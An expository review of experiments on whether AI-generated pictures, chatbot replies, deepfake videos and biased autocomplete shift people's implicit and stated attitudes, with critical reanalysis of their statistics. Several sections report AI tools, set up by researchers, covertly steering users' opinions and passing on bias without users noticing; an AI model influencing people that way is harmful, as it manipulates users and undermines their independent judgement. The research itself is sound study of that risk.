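Röhner and Lai applied a diffusion model to data from 23,342 people across both contests. For each person, they estimated ease of decision, response caution and non-decision time separately for the two pairings. In the control groups, people found it much easier to pair white with good than Black with good (a gap of 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations) and were more cautious in the harder pairing (a gap of 0.3 to 0.6). The table shows how much each procedure narrowed these two gaps, as effect sizes d.

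| Intervention | Gap in ease of decision | Gap in response caution |
|---|---|---|
| Story of attack and rescue | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Planning to think "good" | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Dodgeball | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Nuclear war story | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Practising the IAT | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Pressing a key for Black faces with good words | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Seeing faces paired with words | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Multiculturalism | 0.18 | 0.14 |
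| Instructions for faking | 0.30 | 0.52 |

All eight real interventions changed both ease and caution. Röhner and Lai think the associations probably weakened, and that caution may have evened out because the two pairings had become closer in difficulty. They also suggest the interventions made people want to be fair, and therefore equally careful in both pairings.

The faking group's results make it harder to treat ease of decision as a pure measure of association. The group's gap in ease narrowed as much as the dodgeball group's, yet hardly anyone would say that telling people to slow down in one pairing and speed up in the other had changed their attitudes. Röhner and Lai suggest that fakers may form temporary associations to help them carry out the task. If so, a change in ease of decision can't by itself show that an attitude has changed. Looking at ease and caution together is more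 informative, because faking affected caution far more than ease, whereas seven of the eight real interventions affected ease slightly more than caution.

Among the nine interventions that had not changed D, thinking about racial injustice narrowed the gap in ease (0.15). Reading a list of mostly Black basketball stars (0.25) and watching a video of admirable behaviour (0.23) narrowed the gap in caution. The other six changed neither. Only faking (0.13) and the task of pressing a key for certain pairs (0.08) affected non-decision time. In that task, people had learned when to press and when to hold back, and the habit may have interfered with the IAT. After the delay, the only effect left was a small one on caution among people who had planned to think "good" (0.14).

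In *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, Calanchini, Lai and Klauer examine how well people hold back an association, an ability that a diffusion model leaves out. They use data from more than 20,000 people who went through the same interventions.

### Interventions for workplaces

*Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 30 articles from 2005 to 2015 that tested interventions to reduce bias in adults, using the IAT or a similar task. The articles covered 47 interventions, 18 of them from the 2014 contest.

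Seven of the eight interventions that exposed people to others who defy a stereotype worked at least once, as did all five that paired faces with words. Only four worked out of the eleven that asked people to imagine another group's point of view, learn about its situation or picture meeting its members. Four of the eight interventions that appealed to equality worked.

These counts look more encouraging than they should, because an intervention that failed several times and then succeeded still counts as having worked. For example, the plain version of pairing faces with words had no significant effect in the first two studies of the 2014 contest. Even an intervention with no effect has about a 10% chance of producing at least one significant reduction in four tests. The counts also don't reflect the size of the effects or whether they lasted. FitzGerald and colleagues draw no strong conclusions,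 partly because many of the articles described their statistics poorly. They also found one study in which white people who controlled a Black avatar showed more racial bias afterwards than those who had a white one.

Of the 47 interventions in the review, 34 dealt with bias between Black and white people and only one dealt with gender. Eight articles measured stereotypes, such as the one that links men with science, and only three interventions reduced any of them. Researchers who test whether AI pictures change gender stereotypes therefore have to rely mostly on evidence about race.

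### Slow change across a population

Average scores can still change over the years. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019) analysed 4.4 million tests Americans took on the Project Implicit website. Between 2007 and 2016, the average implicit preference for straight over gay people fell by about a third, and the preference for white over Black people fell by about 17%. Scores for age and disability hardly changed, and the preference for thin over fat people grew stronger. Their 2022 paper on 1.4 million tests of gender stereotypes found that the links between men and science and between men and careers had weakened by 13% to 19% in about a decade.

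Different people visit the website each year, so these trends do not follow the same individuals over time. A change in who visits could explain part of the trends, although the gender stereotypes weakened in nearly every demographic group.

The yearly change is tiny. If the average D on the race test starts at 0.35, a 17% fall over ten years lowers it by 0.06, while the story of the attack and the rescue lowered D by 0.26 within minutes. That effect was gone days later, when the students had returned to the same campus, friends and media. The slower change may last because people's surroundings have changed too. But many things changed in the United States during those years, including laws, television and the people in public office, and because nobody assigned these changes at random, we can't tell from the trends which of them mattered.

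A single session with twenty pictures could not show whether weekly use of an image generator speeds up such a trend or slows it down. Neither could national averages, because no comparable country is without image generators. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see different pictures over weeks or months.

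## The AI experiments that used the test

Only a few experiments have given people an IAT after showing them AI-generated material, and none followed people through weeks of repeated use. One project tested pictures from an image generator, another tested replies from ChatGPT, and a third tested faked videos and voice recordings. This section also covers an experiment on image search, which involved no generative AI, because researchers who study image generators build on it.

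### A simulated image generator

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the example of the twenty physicists, reported in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. In spring 2024 they asked Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available image generator, for photographs of people in 12 occupations without mentioning gender. Six were stereotypically male, such as physicist and engineer, and six were stereotypically female, such as nurse and librarian. In every occupation, at least three quarters of the pictures matched the stereotype. Only 2% of the pictured software developers looked like women, compared with about 20% of software developers in the United States who are women. They also requested pictures of women and of men in each job so that they could control the mix that participants saw.

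Across three studies, 1,881 people in the United States took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers told them that they were evaluating a prototype. Participants chose each prompt from a list, looked at four pictures and said how many of them looked like real photographs. The pictures came from the stock that the researchers had prepared, so nobody was using a live generator. In the first study, chance decided which of five mixes a person saw:

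- only the stereotypical gender in each occupation, with men as physicists and women as nurses;
- three pictures of the stereotypical gender and one picked at random;
- two women and two men in each occupation;
- only the counter-stereotypic gender, with women as physicists and men as nurses;
- no occupations at all, only things such as books, phones and a bird (the baseline condition).

Participants then took an IAT on whether they associate men with brilliance and women with friendliness. They sorted words for brilliance, like "genius" and "brainiac", and words for friendliness, like "kindly" and "chatty". Because both qualities are good, the test is less likely to measure how much people like men and women.

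Each person saw a random selection of the pictures, so the results can't depend on a few odd ones. Asking people to spot real photographs also gave them a reason to look closely without any mention of gender. The baseline condition is less satisfactory, because people in it saw only 24 pictures, from six prompts, while everyone else saw those plus 48 pictures of people at work. The groups therefore differed in how long they spent on the task and whether they saw any people, as well as in the stereotypes they saw.

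### Pictures that fit the stereotype

The stereotypical pictures did not raise bias. The average D was 0.20 in the baseline group, 0.18 in the group that saw only stereotypical pictures, and 0.15 in the group that saw mostly stereotypical pictures. For the group that saw only stereotypical pictures, the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 0.27 standard deviations to an increase of 0.16. This excludes the average increase of 0.25 that Forscher and colleagues found when procedures directly strengthened an association and the outcome was an IAT. A small increase is still possible, but this is stronger evidence against an effect than a nonsignificant result alone.

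Sim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of an increase. The more plausible one is that people saw too few pictures. The other is that the bias was already so strong that a few more pictures could not add to it, but an average D of 0.20 is not especially strong. The control group in the last study of the 2014 contest averaged 0.42 on the race test, and D can go up to about 2, so there was plenty of room for an increase.

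The image-search experiment suggests the opposite. In March 2022, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had two groups of participants look up occupations, 22 per person, from a list that ranged from astronaut to dressmaker (*Online images amplify gender bias*, 2024). One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After every search, people in all three groups rated an occupation on a slider from female to male. They took an IAT on men and science right after finishing the whole task and again three days later. The main comparison of the three groups included 423 people.

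Immediately after the searches, the average D was 0.11 higher in the image group than in the control group (p = 0.005, which means that if the searches made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 experiments). If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.40, the effect is about d = 0.3, which is above the upper end of the interval from Sim and colleagues' first study. The text group's average was 0.06 above the control group's (p = 0.24) and 0.05 below the image group's (p = 0.09), and neither difference was statistically significant. This is fair evidence that looking up pictures of people at work raises IAT scores compared with looking up apples, but only weak evidence that pictures raise them more than text does.

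A Stanford University news article (2024) says that gender bias intensified when people searched for images rather than text, as measured by both the slider and the IAT. The slider results support this, but the IAT results do not establish it. The article also quotes Guilbeault on the follow-up after three days: "It's not a flash in the pan." Guilbeault and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call the IAT results "suggestive" because the scores were less stable across their studies than the slider ratings, which they treat as their main result.

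They report that, after three days, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. An effect that lasts this long would be unusual, because in the 2016 study by Lai and colleagues the effects of eight interventions had almost vanished after a few days. The comparison also doesn't show that pictures have a more lasting effect than text, because one group can be just above the threshold for significance and another just below it without the two differing much. The three-day result should be replicated with more people before anyone relies on it.

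Several differences could explain why the search experiment found an increase and the image-generator experiment did not. The search task and tests took about 35 minutes, compared with 15 for the simulated generator. In the search experiment, people in the image group had to think about the gender of an occupation right after choosing a picture of someone in it. Their IAT was also closer to what they had seen, since both the occupations and the test words came from the sciences and the arts. In the image-generator experiment, a picture of a male physicist had to affect how quickly people sorted the word "brainiac". Chance may also have contributed.

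A search engine finds pictures that people have put online, whereas an image generator makes new ones. Guilbeault and colleagues mention image generators only as a likely next step in the same development. Their worry is reasonable, since a generator's pictures can be even more uniform than search results, but their experiment did not test it. Sim and colleagues tested it and found no increase.

People who had searched for images also gave more stereotypical ratings when asked directly, so the effect of the search was not hidden. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), they rated "model" at −0.62 on average, while the text group rated it at −0.32.

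### Pictures that contradict the stereotype

All three studies by Sim and colleagues compared the counter-stereotypic pictures with the baseline pictures of objects. In the table, a positive effect means that people who saw the counter-stereotypic pictures showed less bias.

| | Average D, counter-stereotypic | Average D, baseline | Effect d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.009 |
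| Study 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Study 3 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.49 |

The three results are easier to judge together. Each group had about 170 people, so the standard error of each effect is roughly

√(2 / 170) ≈ 0.108

Because the studies were almost the same size, we can simply average the effects:

(0.29 + 0.13 − 0.08) / 3 ≈ 0.11

The standard error of an average of three such effects is

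0.108 / √3 ≈ 0.063

and the 95% interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about −0.01 to 0.23. Weighting the studies by their exact sizes gives the same answer. The best estimate is a small reduction in bias, worth about 0.04 on the D scale, but the data are also compatible with no reduction at all.

The studies disagree noticeably with each other. To see how much, we can express each study's distance from the average in standard errors, square it and add up the results:

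(0.18 / 0.108)² + (0.02 / 0.108)² + (0.19 / 0.108)² ≈ 5.9

If the true effect were the same in all three studies, chance would produce a total this large only about 5% of the time, so the true effect may have differed between studies. If we allow for that, the average stays at 0.11 but the interval widens to about −0.10 to 0.32.

Sim and colleagues say they don't know why the effect disappeared in Study 3. They note that they ran it in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, when people may have been worn out by news about diversity programmes and AI. That may be right, but they did not test it, and one could find a similar explanation for almost any month. A simpler explanation is that the effect is small and the studies were too small to measure it well. The researchers chose the group sizes to detect an effect of 0.30. With 170 people per group, a difference has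 to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would usually miss a true effect of 0.11. When it did find a significant reduction, it would overestimate the effect, as Study 1 probably did.

The group that saw two women and two men in every occupation offers a cleaner comparison. These people saw exactly as many women and as many men as the counter-stereotypic group did, and the only difference was who had which job. In Study 1, their average D was 0.22, the highest of all five groups. Compared with them, the counter-stereotypic group showed less bias by

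(0.22 − 0.10) / 0.33 ≈ 0.36

In Study 3, both groups averaged 0.17, so the effect was zero. The better comparison group therefore doesn't make the result more consistent. The balanced pictures had no effect in either study, which is also odd. If seeing a female physicist weakens the stereotype, seeing two women out of four physicists should weaken it at least a little.

### What the abstract says about Study 2

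Study 2 included a second comparison group, which took the IAT without seeing any pictures. This was sensible, because using an image generator might itself affect the scores. There was little sign that it did. The group that saw no pictures averaged 0.18 and the group that saw objects averaged 0.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the additional group also gave the researchers a choice of baseline. The counter-stereotypic group showed significantly less bias than the group that saw no pictures (d = 0.21, p = 0.049), but not significantly less than the group that saw objects (d = 0.13, p = 0.25). The body of the article reports both results. According to the abstract by Sim and colleagues, bias was significantly lower than after "only gender-neutral output (Studies 1 and 2)". This is wrong for Study 2, because the significant comparison was with the group that saw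 no pictures. The abstract also doesn't mention that the effect did not appear in Study 3.

The choice of baseline changes the pooled result. If we use the group without pictures for Study 2, the average becomes

(0.29 + 0.21 − 0.08) / 3 = 0.14

with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.26, which no longer includes zero. The group that saw objects is the better baseline, because its members also used the simulated generator and had a session of the same advertised length. The group without pictures had an 8-minute study instead of a 15-minute one. Even so, a conclusion that depends on this choice is fragile.

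*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* found no sign that stereotypical pictures make people more biased, though someone who reads only the title will probably conclude that they do. The title is defensible if a set of exclusively female physicists also counts as biased output, but it then depends on an effect that was clear in one study out of three.

The article also reports that counter-stereotypic pictures had a greater effect on some people than on others. In Study 1, the effect depended on how often people used image generators (p = 0.029), but in Study 2 it did not (p = 0.16). The effect also depended on age in Study 2 (p = 0.038), but not in Study 1 (p = 0.80). Neither pattern appeared in both studies, so both are best treated as ideas to test in a future study.

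In both studies, people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views, with correlations of up to .21 in Study 2. Sim and colleagues take this as a hint that repeated exposure could have long-term consequences, but they stress that it is only a correlation. Men scored higher on the sexism scales, so if men also use image generators more than women do, a correlation would appear even if the generators had no effect on attitudes.

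In Study 1, the pictures did not change what people said about gender and brilliance. But the pooled effect on the IAT is too uncertain to show that the two measures responded differently, and nobody tested whether participants were concealing anything.

According to a footnote, some participants in Study 1 took the IAT again about ten weeks later, without seeing more pictures. The details are in the online appendix, and the article's conclusions don't rely on them. Even if everyone had come back and an effect of 0.11 had not faded, groups of about 165 people would have been too small to detect it.

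To their credit, Sim and colleagues published the failed replication in the same article as the original finding, reported averages and standard deviations for every group, and put their data online. The article doesn't separate the speed and errors behind its D scores, but other researchers could use the data to check for response caution.

### Written replies to stereotypes

Text might work better than pictures, because it can say outright that a stereotype is wrong. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, tested this with short exchanges in the style of social media. ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-3.5, wrote the replies. After exclusions, the main study had 1,247 participants in the United States, who each read ten exchanges. Chance assigned them to one of four groups:

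- The control group read ten exchanges on neutral topics such as hiking.
- The stereotype group read five neutral exchanges and five in which someone stated a stereotype, for example that women are bad at science, and got a noncommittal reply.
- A third group saw the same stereotypes, but the replies said that the trait can occur in anyone, whatever their gender.
- A fourth group saw the same stereotypes with replies that offered contrary facts, for example that women earn about half of all science and engineering bachelor's degrees.

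Everyone then took an IAT on whether they associate men with careers and women with family. The four groups' average D scores differed very little, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 312 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of around 0.22 or more, so the replies are unlikely to have had a moderate effect on the average reader.

Readers had a better opinion of the replies, giving the two kinds average ratings of 63 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how effectively they challenged stereotypes. These ratings had practically no relation to the readers' own IAT scores (r = −.02). People who test an anti-prejudice AI tool by asking users whether it seems effective could therefore be badly misled.

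Kiritchenko and colleagues then broke down the results by gender (men and women), by age (up to 35 and over 35), and by both together. They highlight five differences, all between the group that read contrary facts and the control group.

| Participants | Bias after reading contrary facts | p |
|---|---|---|
| Men | lower | 0.08 |
| People over 35 | lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | lower | 0.03 |
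| Men over 35 | lower | 0.08 |
| Women up to 35 | higher | 0.09 |

They describe all five as significant, but the usual threshold is 0.05, and only two of the five are below it.

Two significant results are also not many for the number of comparisons. Men, women, younger people, older people and the four combinations of age and gender make eight subgroups. Comparing three groups with the control group in each of them gives

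8 × 3 = 24 comparisons

If the texts had no effect, we would expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 of these comparisons to have a p-value below 0.05, and the study found two. At a threshold of 0.10, which would include all five results, we would expect 2.4. If we count comparisons between every pair of groups, there are 48, and the expected numbers double to 2.4 and 4.8. The smallest p-value, 0.01, would not be significant after a standard correction for 24 comparisons.

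The five results also come from overlapping groups, so they are not independent evidence. Nearly all the participants over 35 appear in the table twice, once as a single group and once divided into men and women, and the men over 35 appear a third time among all men. A chance difference among older participants would therefore show up in several rows.

All the comparisons also use the same control group, so an unusual control group can create several apparent effects at once. Among people up to 35, the control group had the lowest average D of the four groups (0.44). This could be because all three kinds of exchange involving stereotypes increased bias in younger people, or because chance put younger people with low scores into the control group.

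One part of the pattern is harder to dismiss. In younger women, bias was higher by about 1.70 standard errors after reading contrary facts, and in older women it was lower by about 2.17. If the two estimates are equally precise, the difference between them is

(1.70 + 2.17) / √2 ≈ 2.7 standard errors

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. That would be impressive if the researchers had predicted it. But they said they had expected the counter-statements to reduce bias, and this is the most striking contrast among many that one could pick out afterwards. If the sample divided evenly, there were only about 78 younger women in each group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.45. Someone should test the age difference in new participants, with the boundary of 35 fixed beforehand.

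Even if the difference is real, the replies may not have caused it. The control group saw no stereotypes, so a comparison with it mixes the effect of the stereotypes with the effect of the replies. Isolating the effect of the replies requires comparing people who saw the same stereotypes but different replies. The researchers had a group suited to this comparison, but none of the five results uses it. In younger people, bias was higher in all three groups that saw stereotypes, whatever the reply, which would suggest that the stereotypes caused any real increase.

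Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude that such interventions should adapt to the age and gender of the audience. That conclusion is premature, because the researchers divided the sample into ever smaller groups, which would have produced small differences in both directions even if the replies had no effect on anyone.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that the IAT and the questionnaire measured the same thing. In the control group, women had a higher average D than men (0.55 compared with 0.42), but they agreed less with sexist statements. Among both women and men, the two measures were practically uncorrelated. The IAT may be detecting something that people don't report. It may also be that women with jobs and children have many reasons to connect women with family, even if they don't think women belong at home.

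### A stranger in a faked video

The largest effects by far come from experiments that measured attitudes toward a man participants had never seen before. In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues (2021) ran seven studies with 2,558 participants. They preregistered all seven, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the first two, people watched a genuine video of "Chris", who said either very good or very bad things about himself. They then took an IAT about him and answered questions about how much they liked him.

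In later studies, the researchers used AI to change what Chris said. They replaced his flattering statements about himself in genuine videos with unflattering ones, and vice versa. In two other studies, they trained a speech generator on his voice and used it to produce the statements as audio.

People who watched a faked video of the good Chris differed on the IAT from those who watched a faked video of the bad Chris by 1.16 standard deviations in one study, and by 1.36 in two others that used a different faking method. The difference was 1.41 for audio and 1.37 for the genuine videos. Almost all the brief interventions in earlier research had effects well below half that size.

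Part of the gap arises because Forscher and colleagues' averages compare a procedure with a neutral condition, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared two groups that they had pushed in opposite directions. If the good and the bad video were equally effective, each moved the average by about 0.6 or 0.7, which is still a large effect. This shows that IAT scores can change in response to AI content within one short online session, so the weak results for gender stereotypes can't simply be due to the test being unable to detect change.

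The faked material was about 97% as effective as the genuine material in changing IAT scores, with an interval from 76% to 121%. Chris's words seem to have changed the scores, and it mattered little whether he had really said them. The fakes still influenced people who knew that such fakes exist and had correctly recognised one. Among them, the difference on the IAT was 1.35.

However, these attitudes were not hidden. When asked directly, people who had heard good things about Chris liked him far more than people who had heard bad things, with differences of 2.24 to 3.21 standard deviations for the fakes. The differences were larger than those on the IAT, at least partly because ratings contain less random error. Even viewers who had recognised the fake said they liked or disliked him in line with what they had heard.

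### Why new attitudes move more easily

A viewer who has never heard of Chris has nothing to weigh against the video. Stereotypes are different because they rest on years of experience. Suppose someone has come across 500 physicists in school, films and the news, and 450 of them were men. In the image-generator experiment, people in the counter-stereotypic group saw four pictures of female physicists. If an association simply followed the share of examples a person has seen, the share of women would rise from 50 out of 500, or 10%, to

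54 / 504 ≈ 10.7%

Everything the viewer knows about Chris comes from the video. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because recent examples are easier to remember than old ones and should count for more. But that advantage fades over time, which would explain why interventions can change scores for familiar groups for a few minutes yet have almost no lasting effect.

It is also easier to treat a member of a group as an exception. Someone who sees a female physicist can decide that she is unusual, or that the image generator made a mistake, and still think of physicists as men. When Chris says something terrible about himself, it applies directly to the person the test is about. The pictures are less directly related to their test, because they show women in certain jobs while the test is about women and brilliance.

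A more technical reason is that people all start with the same attitude toward a stranger. Nobody had an opinion of Chris before the video, but people already differ in how strongly they associate men with brilliance. These existing differences increase the spread of scores within each group, so the same change in D produces a smaller d.

But newness alone doesn't guarantee a strong effect on indirect measures. In *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, the new implicit attitudes had a strength of only 0.22 when the procedure pushed people's explicit attitudes in the opposite direction. Everything Chris said pushed implicit and explicit attitudes in the same direction, and the large effects may depend on that. If so, AI content would change IAT scores most where it also changes what people openly say.

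So it is plausible that an AI system could quickly shape people's automatic reactions to an unfamiliar politician, company or product. The videos of Chris provide little evidence about whether it could do the same to their reactions to women in science.

### Conversations with chatbots

Participants in these experiments looked at pictures, read exchanges between other people or watched a video. None of them talked to an AI system. A conversation could have a stronger effect, because a chatbot can answer objections and keep going for as long as the person does. It could also have a weaker effect, because people who notice a chatbot pushing an opinion can argue back.

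As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people an IAT after a real conversation with a current chatbot. Anyone who says that talking to chatbots shifts IAT-measured implicit attitudes is therefore extrapolating from other material.

The closest study has only been planned. Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, propose to have 70 white university students talk to an AI-driven 3D character on three consecutive days. The character is Black for some students and white for the others. The conversations start with personal matters, then draw attention to the groups each belongs to, and end with a joint task. The researchers plan to measure attitudes before and after. Contact would last much longer than in the other experiments, but with about 35 students per character, the study could reliably detect only a large difference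 between the two conditions.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the models rather than their users, so it provides no evidence about whether AI systems shift people's hidden attitudes.

Experiments on how people react to biased chatbots or simulated AI have mostly measured what people say or choose. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 adults in the United States. When a chatbot repeated the stereotype about gender and mathematics, politically conservative women considered the stereotype more accurate if the chatbot had lifelike features. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants picked traits for men and women, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Their choices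 became more or less stereotypical depending on the bias in the suggestions. Both studies measured the influence directly in people's judgements and choices, rather than inferring it from how fast they pressed a key.

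## When the influence goes unnoticed: AI studies of stated attitudes and choices

Experiments that ask people for their opinions, or have them choose between options, have found effects of AI more consistently than experiments that use the IAT. In some of the opinion and choice experiments, most participants denied that the AI had influenced them. This is evidence of a hidden influence on explicit attitudes, but not of a change in implicit attitudes, because these experiments did not measure them.

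### Writing with biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, which 500 independent judges rated, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

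Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could press tab to accept them. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinions on the tests and on unrelated topics, which disguised the study's purpose.

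On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. So the effect depends on how people come across the arguments, but the comparison doesn't explain why. Autocomplete may have made people read the arguments more closely, since a list is easy to skim but a suggestion appears mid-sentence, when the writer is looking for something to say.

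About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to change people's views. But these people chose not to accept any words, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. Some may have accepted none because they already supported the tests and had plenty of their own arguments, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may have rejected the suggestions because they disagreed, which would hide part of it. An experiment could settle this by showing some randomly chosen writers suggestions that they cannot accept.

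In the second experiment, 1,097 participants who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal, depending on the topic. Users' opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's stayed the same.

Williams-Ceci suggests three possible explanations, which the experiments could not distinguish. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had just written. They may have inferred their opinion from their own essay, much as a reader would. Or the AI's arguments may have been the ones that came to mind most easily. If so, the effect should fade quickly, as the effects of brief interventions on IAT scores did. Both experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so they cannot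 show whether the change lasted.

### What the writers noticed

Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) likewise describes the shift in the 2023 experiment as often happening without users' awareness. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who worked on all three experiments, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations". People could see the suggestions, so they missed either the slant or its effect on them.

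The question about balance is hard to interpret because people tend to find arguments balanced when they agree with them. Someone persuaded by the suggestions may therefore call them balanced.

The denials are more informative, but some of them may have been correct. An average shift can come from a small change in everyone or a larger change in a few:

average shift = share of people influenced × average shift among those people

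If half of the users moved by one point and the others did not move at all, the average shift is half a point, and half of the users can truthfully say that the AI did not influence them. We can sometimes rule this out. If only 10% admitted an influence and nobody else had been influenced, those 10% would have had to move by

0.5 / 0.10 = 5 points

which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. If 40% admitted it, they would have had to move by only 1.25 points. The exact percentage therefore matters a great deal, and Dolan's "most participants" is compatible with either case.

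### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. The experiment could easily have missed a small reduction, however. If the participants were spread evenly over four groups (no AI, AI alone, AI with a warning, and AI with an explanation afterwards), each group had about 274 people. The standard error of a difference between two groups would then be roughly

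√(2 / 274) ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

and a reduction of 0.1 would usually go undetected, although knowing people's earlier opinions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

The wording of a warning may also matter. Dolan says the warning was about bias, while Scientific American says it was about misinformation. A person looking for false statements will find nothing wrong with an argument that is true but one-sided.

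Warnings have worked in a different setting. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for a fictitious medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI. Warning them about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. They could check the AI's answer by looking at the sample again, which people can't do with an opinion on the death penalty.

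If people who know about the bias shift as much as people who don't, the influence does not depend on going unnoticed. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that faked videos changed attitudes even among viewers who had recognised the fake. Perhaps people were persuaded by arguments they found good, and would say so if asked about the arguments rather than the AI.

### Learning a bias from repeated judgements

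Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied people who made many similar judgements alongside a biased AI. In one task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people judged 53% of the sets to be sadder. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets as sadder. People's answers were so inconsistent that leaning towards "sad" was one of the few ways the classifier could predict them better.

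Another 50 people then did the task with this classifier. They gave their own answer to each set, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change theirs. They had called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with the AI, but by the last block, 61% of their initial answers were "sad". Because they gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. People who worked with other people's answers showed no such change. When the researchers passed the AI off as another person, the figure in the last block was only 55%, so people's beliefs about AI seem to have contributed to the effect.

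To find out whether people noticed such an influence, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a display were moving right. Each person worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made random errors. Working with the biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. At the end, they rated how much each algorithm had influenced them from 1 to 7, and rated the accurate one as more influential than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, which in their analysis was as large as the accurate one's.

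The claim of equal influence is weaker than it sounds. The biased algorithm pushed people's estimates in one direction, while the accurate one made their errors smaller, and these are different quantities. To compare them, the researchers divided each change by its starting value. If we do this with the group averages, we get

(2.66 − 0.62) / 0.62 ≈ 3.3 for the biased algorithm

1.55 / 15.03 ≈ 0.10 for the accurate algorithm

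which are far from equal. Glickman and Sharot calculated the ratios for each person and found no significant difference between them. But anyone who starts with almost no bias gets an enormous ratio, and ratios that vary so wildly can hide a real difference. Their other method looked at how far each algorithm's effect on a person stood out from the effects of the other two, which doesn't measure its size. The ratings do show that people felt less influenced by the biased algorithm than by the accurate one. They do not show that people felt no influence.

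### Three hundred financial managers

Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Sim and colleagues later used. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then had 100 people repeatedly look at six faces of different races and genders and choose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in 100 rounds, while the other half saw abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then repeated the task.

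People who saw the generated pictures chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. In the other group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is

(38.2 − 32.4) − (27.3 − 28.4) ≈ 7 percentage points

with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13. The effect is probably real, and a follow-up with a slightly different task replicated it, but its size is very uncertain.

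The change may not have been a prejudice that people picked up without noticing. The researchers showed them 300 portraits labelled as financial managers and then asked what financial managers look like. Some people may have treated the portraits as information about the job, and others may have guessed what the researchers expected. The ratings of influence come from the dot task, so they don't show that people failed to notice the effect of the portraits.

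Sim and colleagues found no increase in IAT scores after participants saw stereotypical pictures, but the participants saw only four pictures for each occupation and took a test about brilliance. The two results are compatible because seeing many pictures can change people's answers about exactly what the pictures show, even if seeing a few doesn't change a more general association.

Glickman and Sharot measured choices right after the pictures and say further research must establish how long the effect lasts. In the face task, the AI was present until the end.

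### Advice that stays on the screen

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* leaves even more doubt about whether anyone's views changed. People chose character traits for strangers in photographs. In two of the four experiments, which had 782 participants in all, the computer highlighted two of the six available traits. In the other two, people read a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5. The advice was stereotypical for some people and counter-stereotypical for others, and the counter-stereotypical advice reversed people's original bias.

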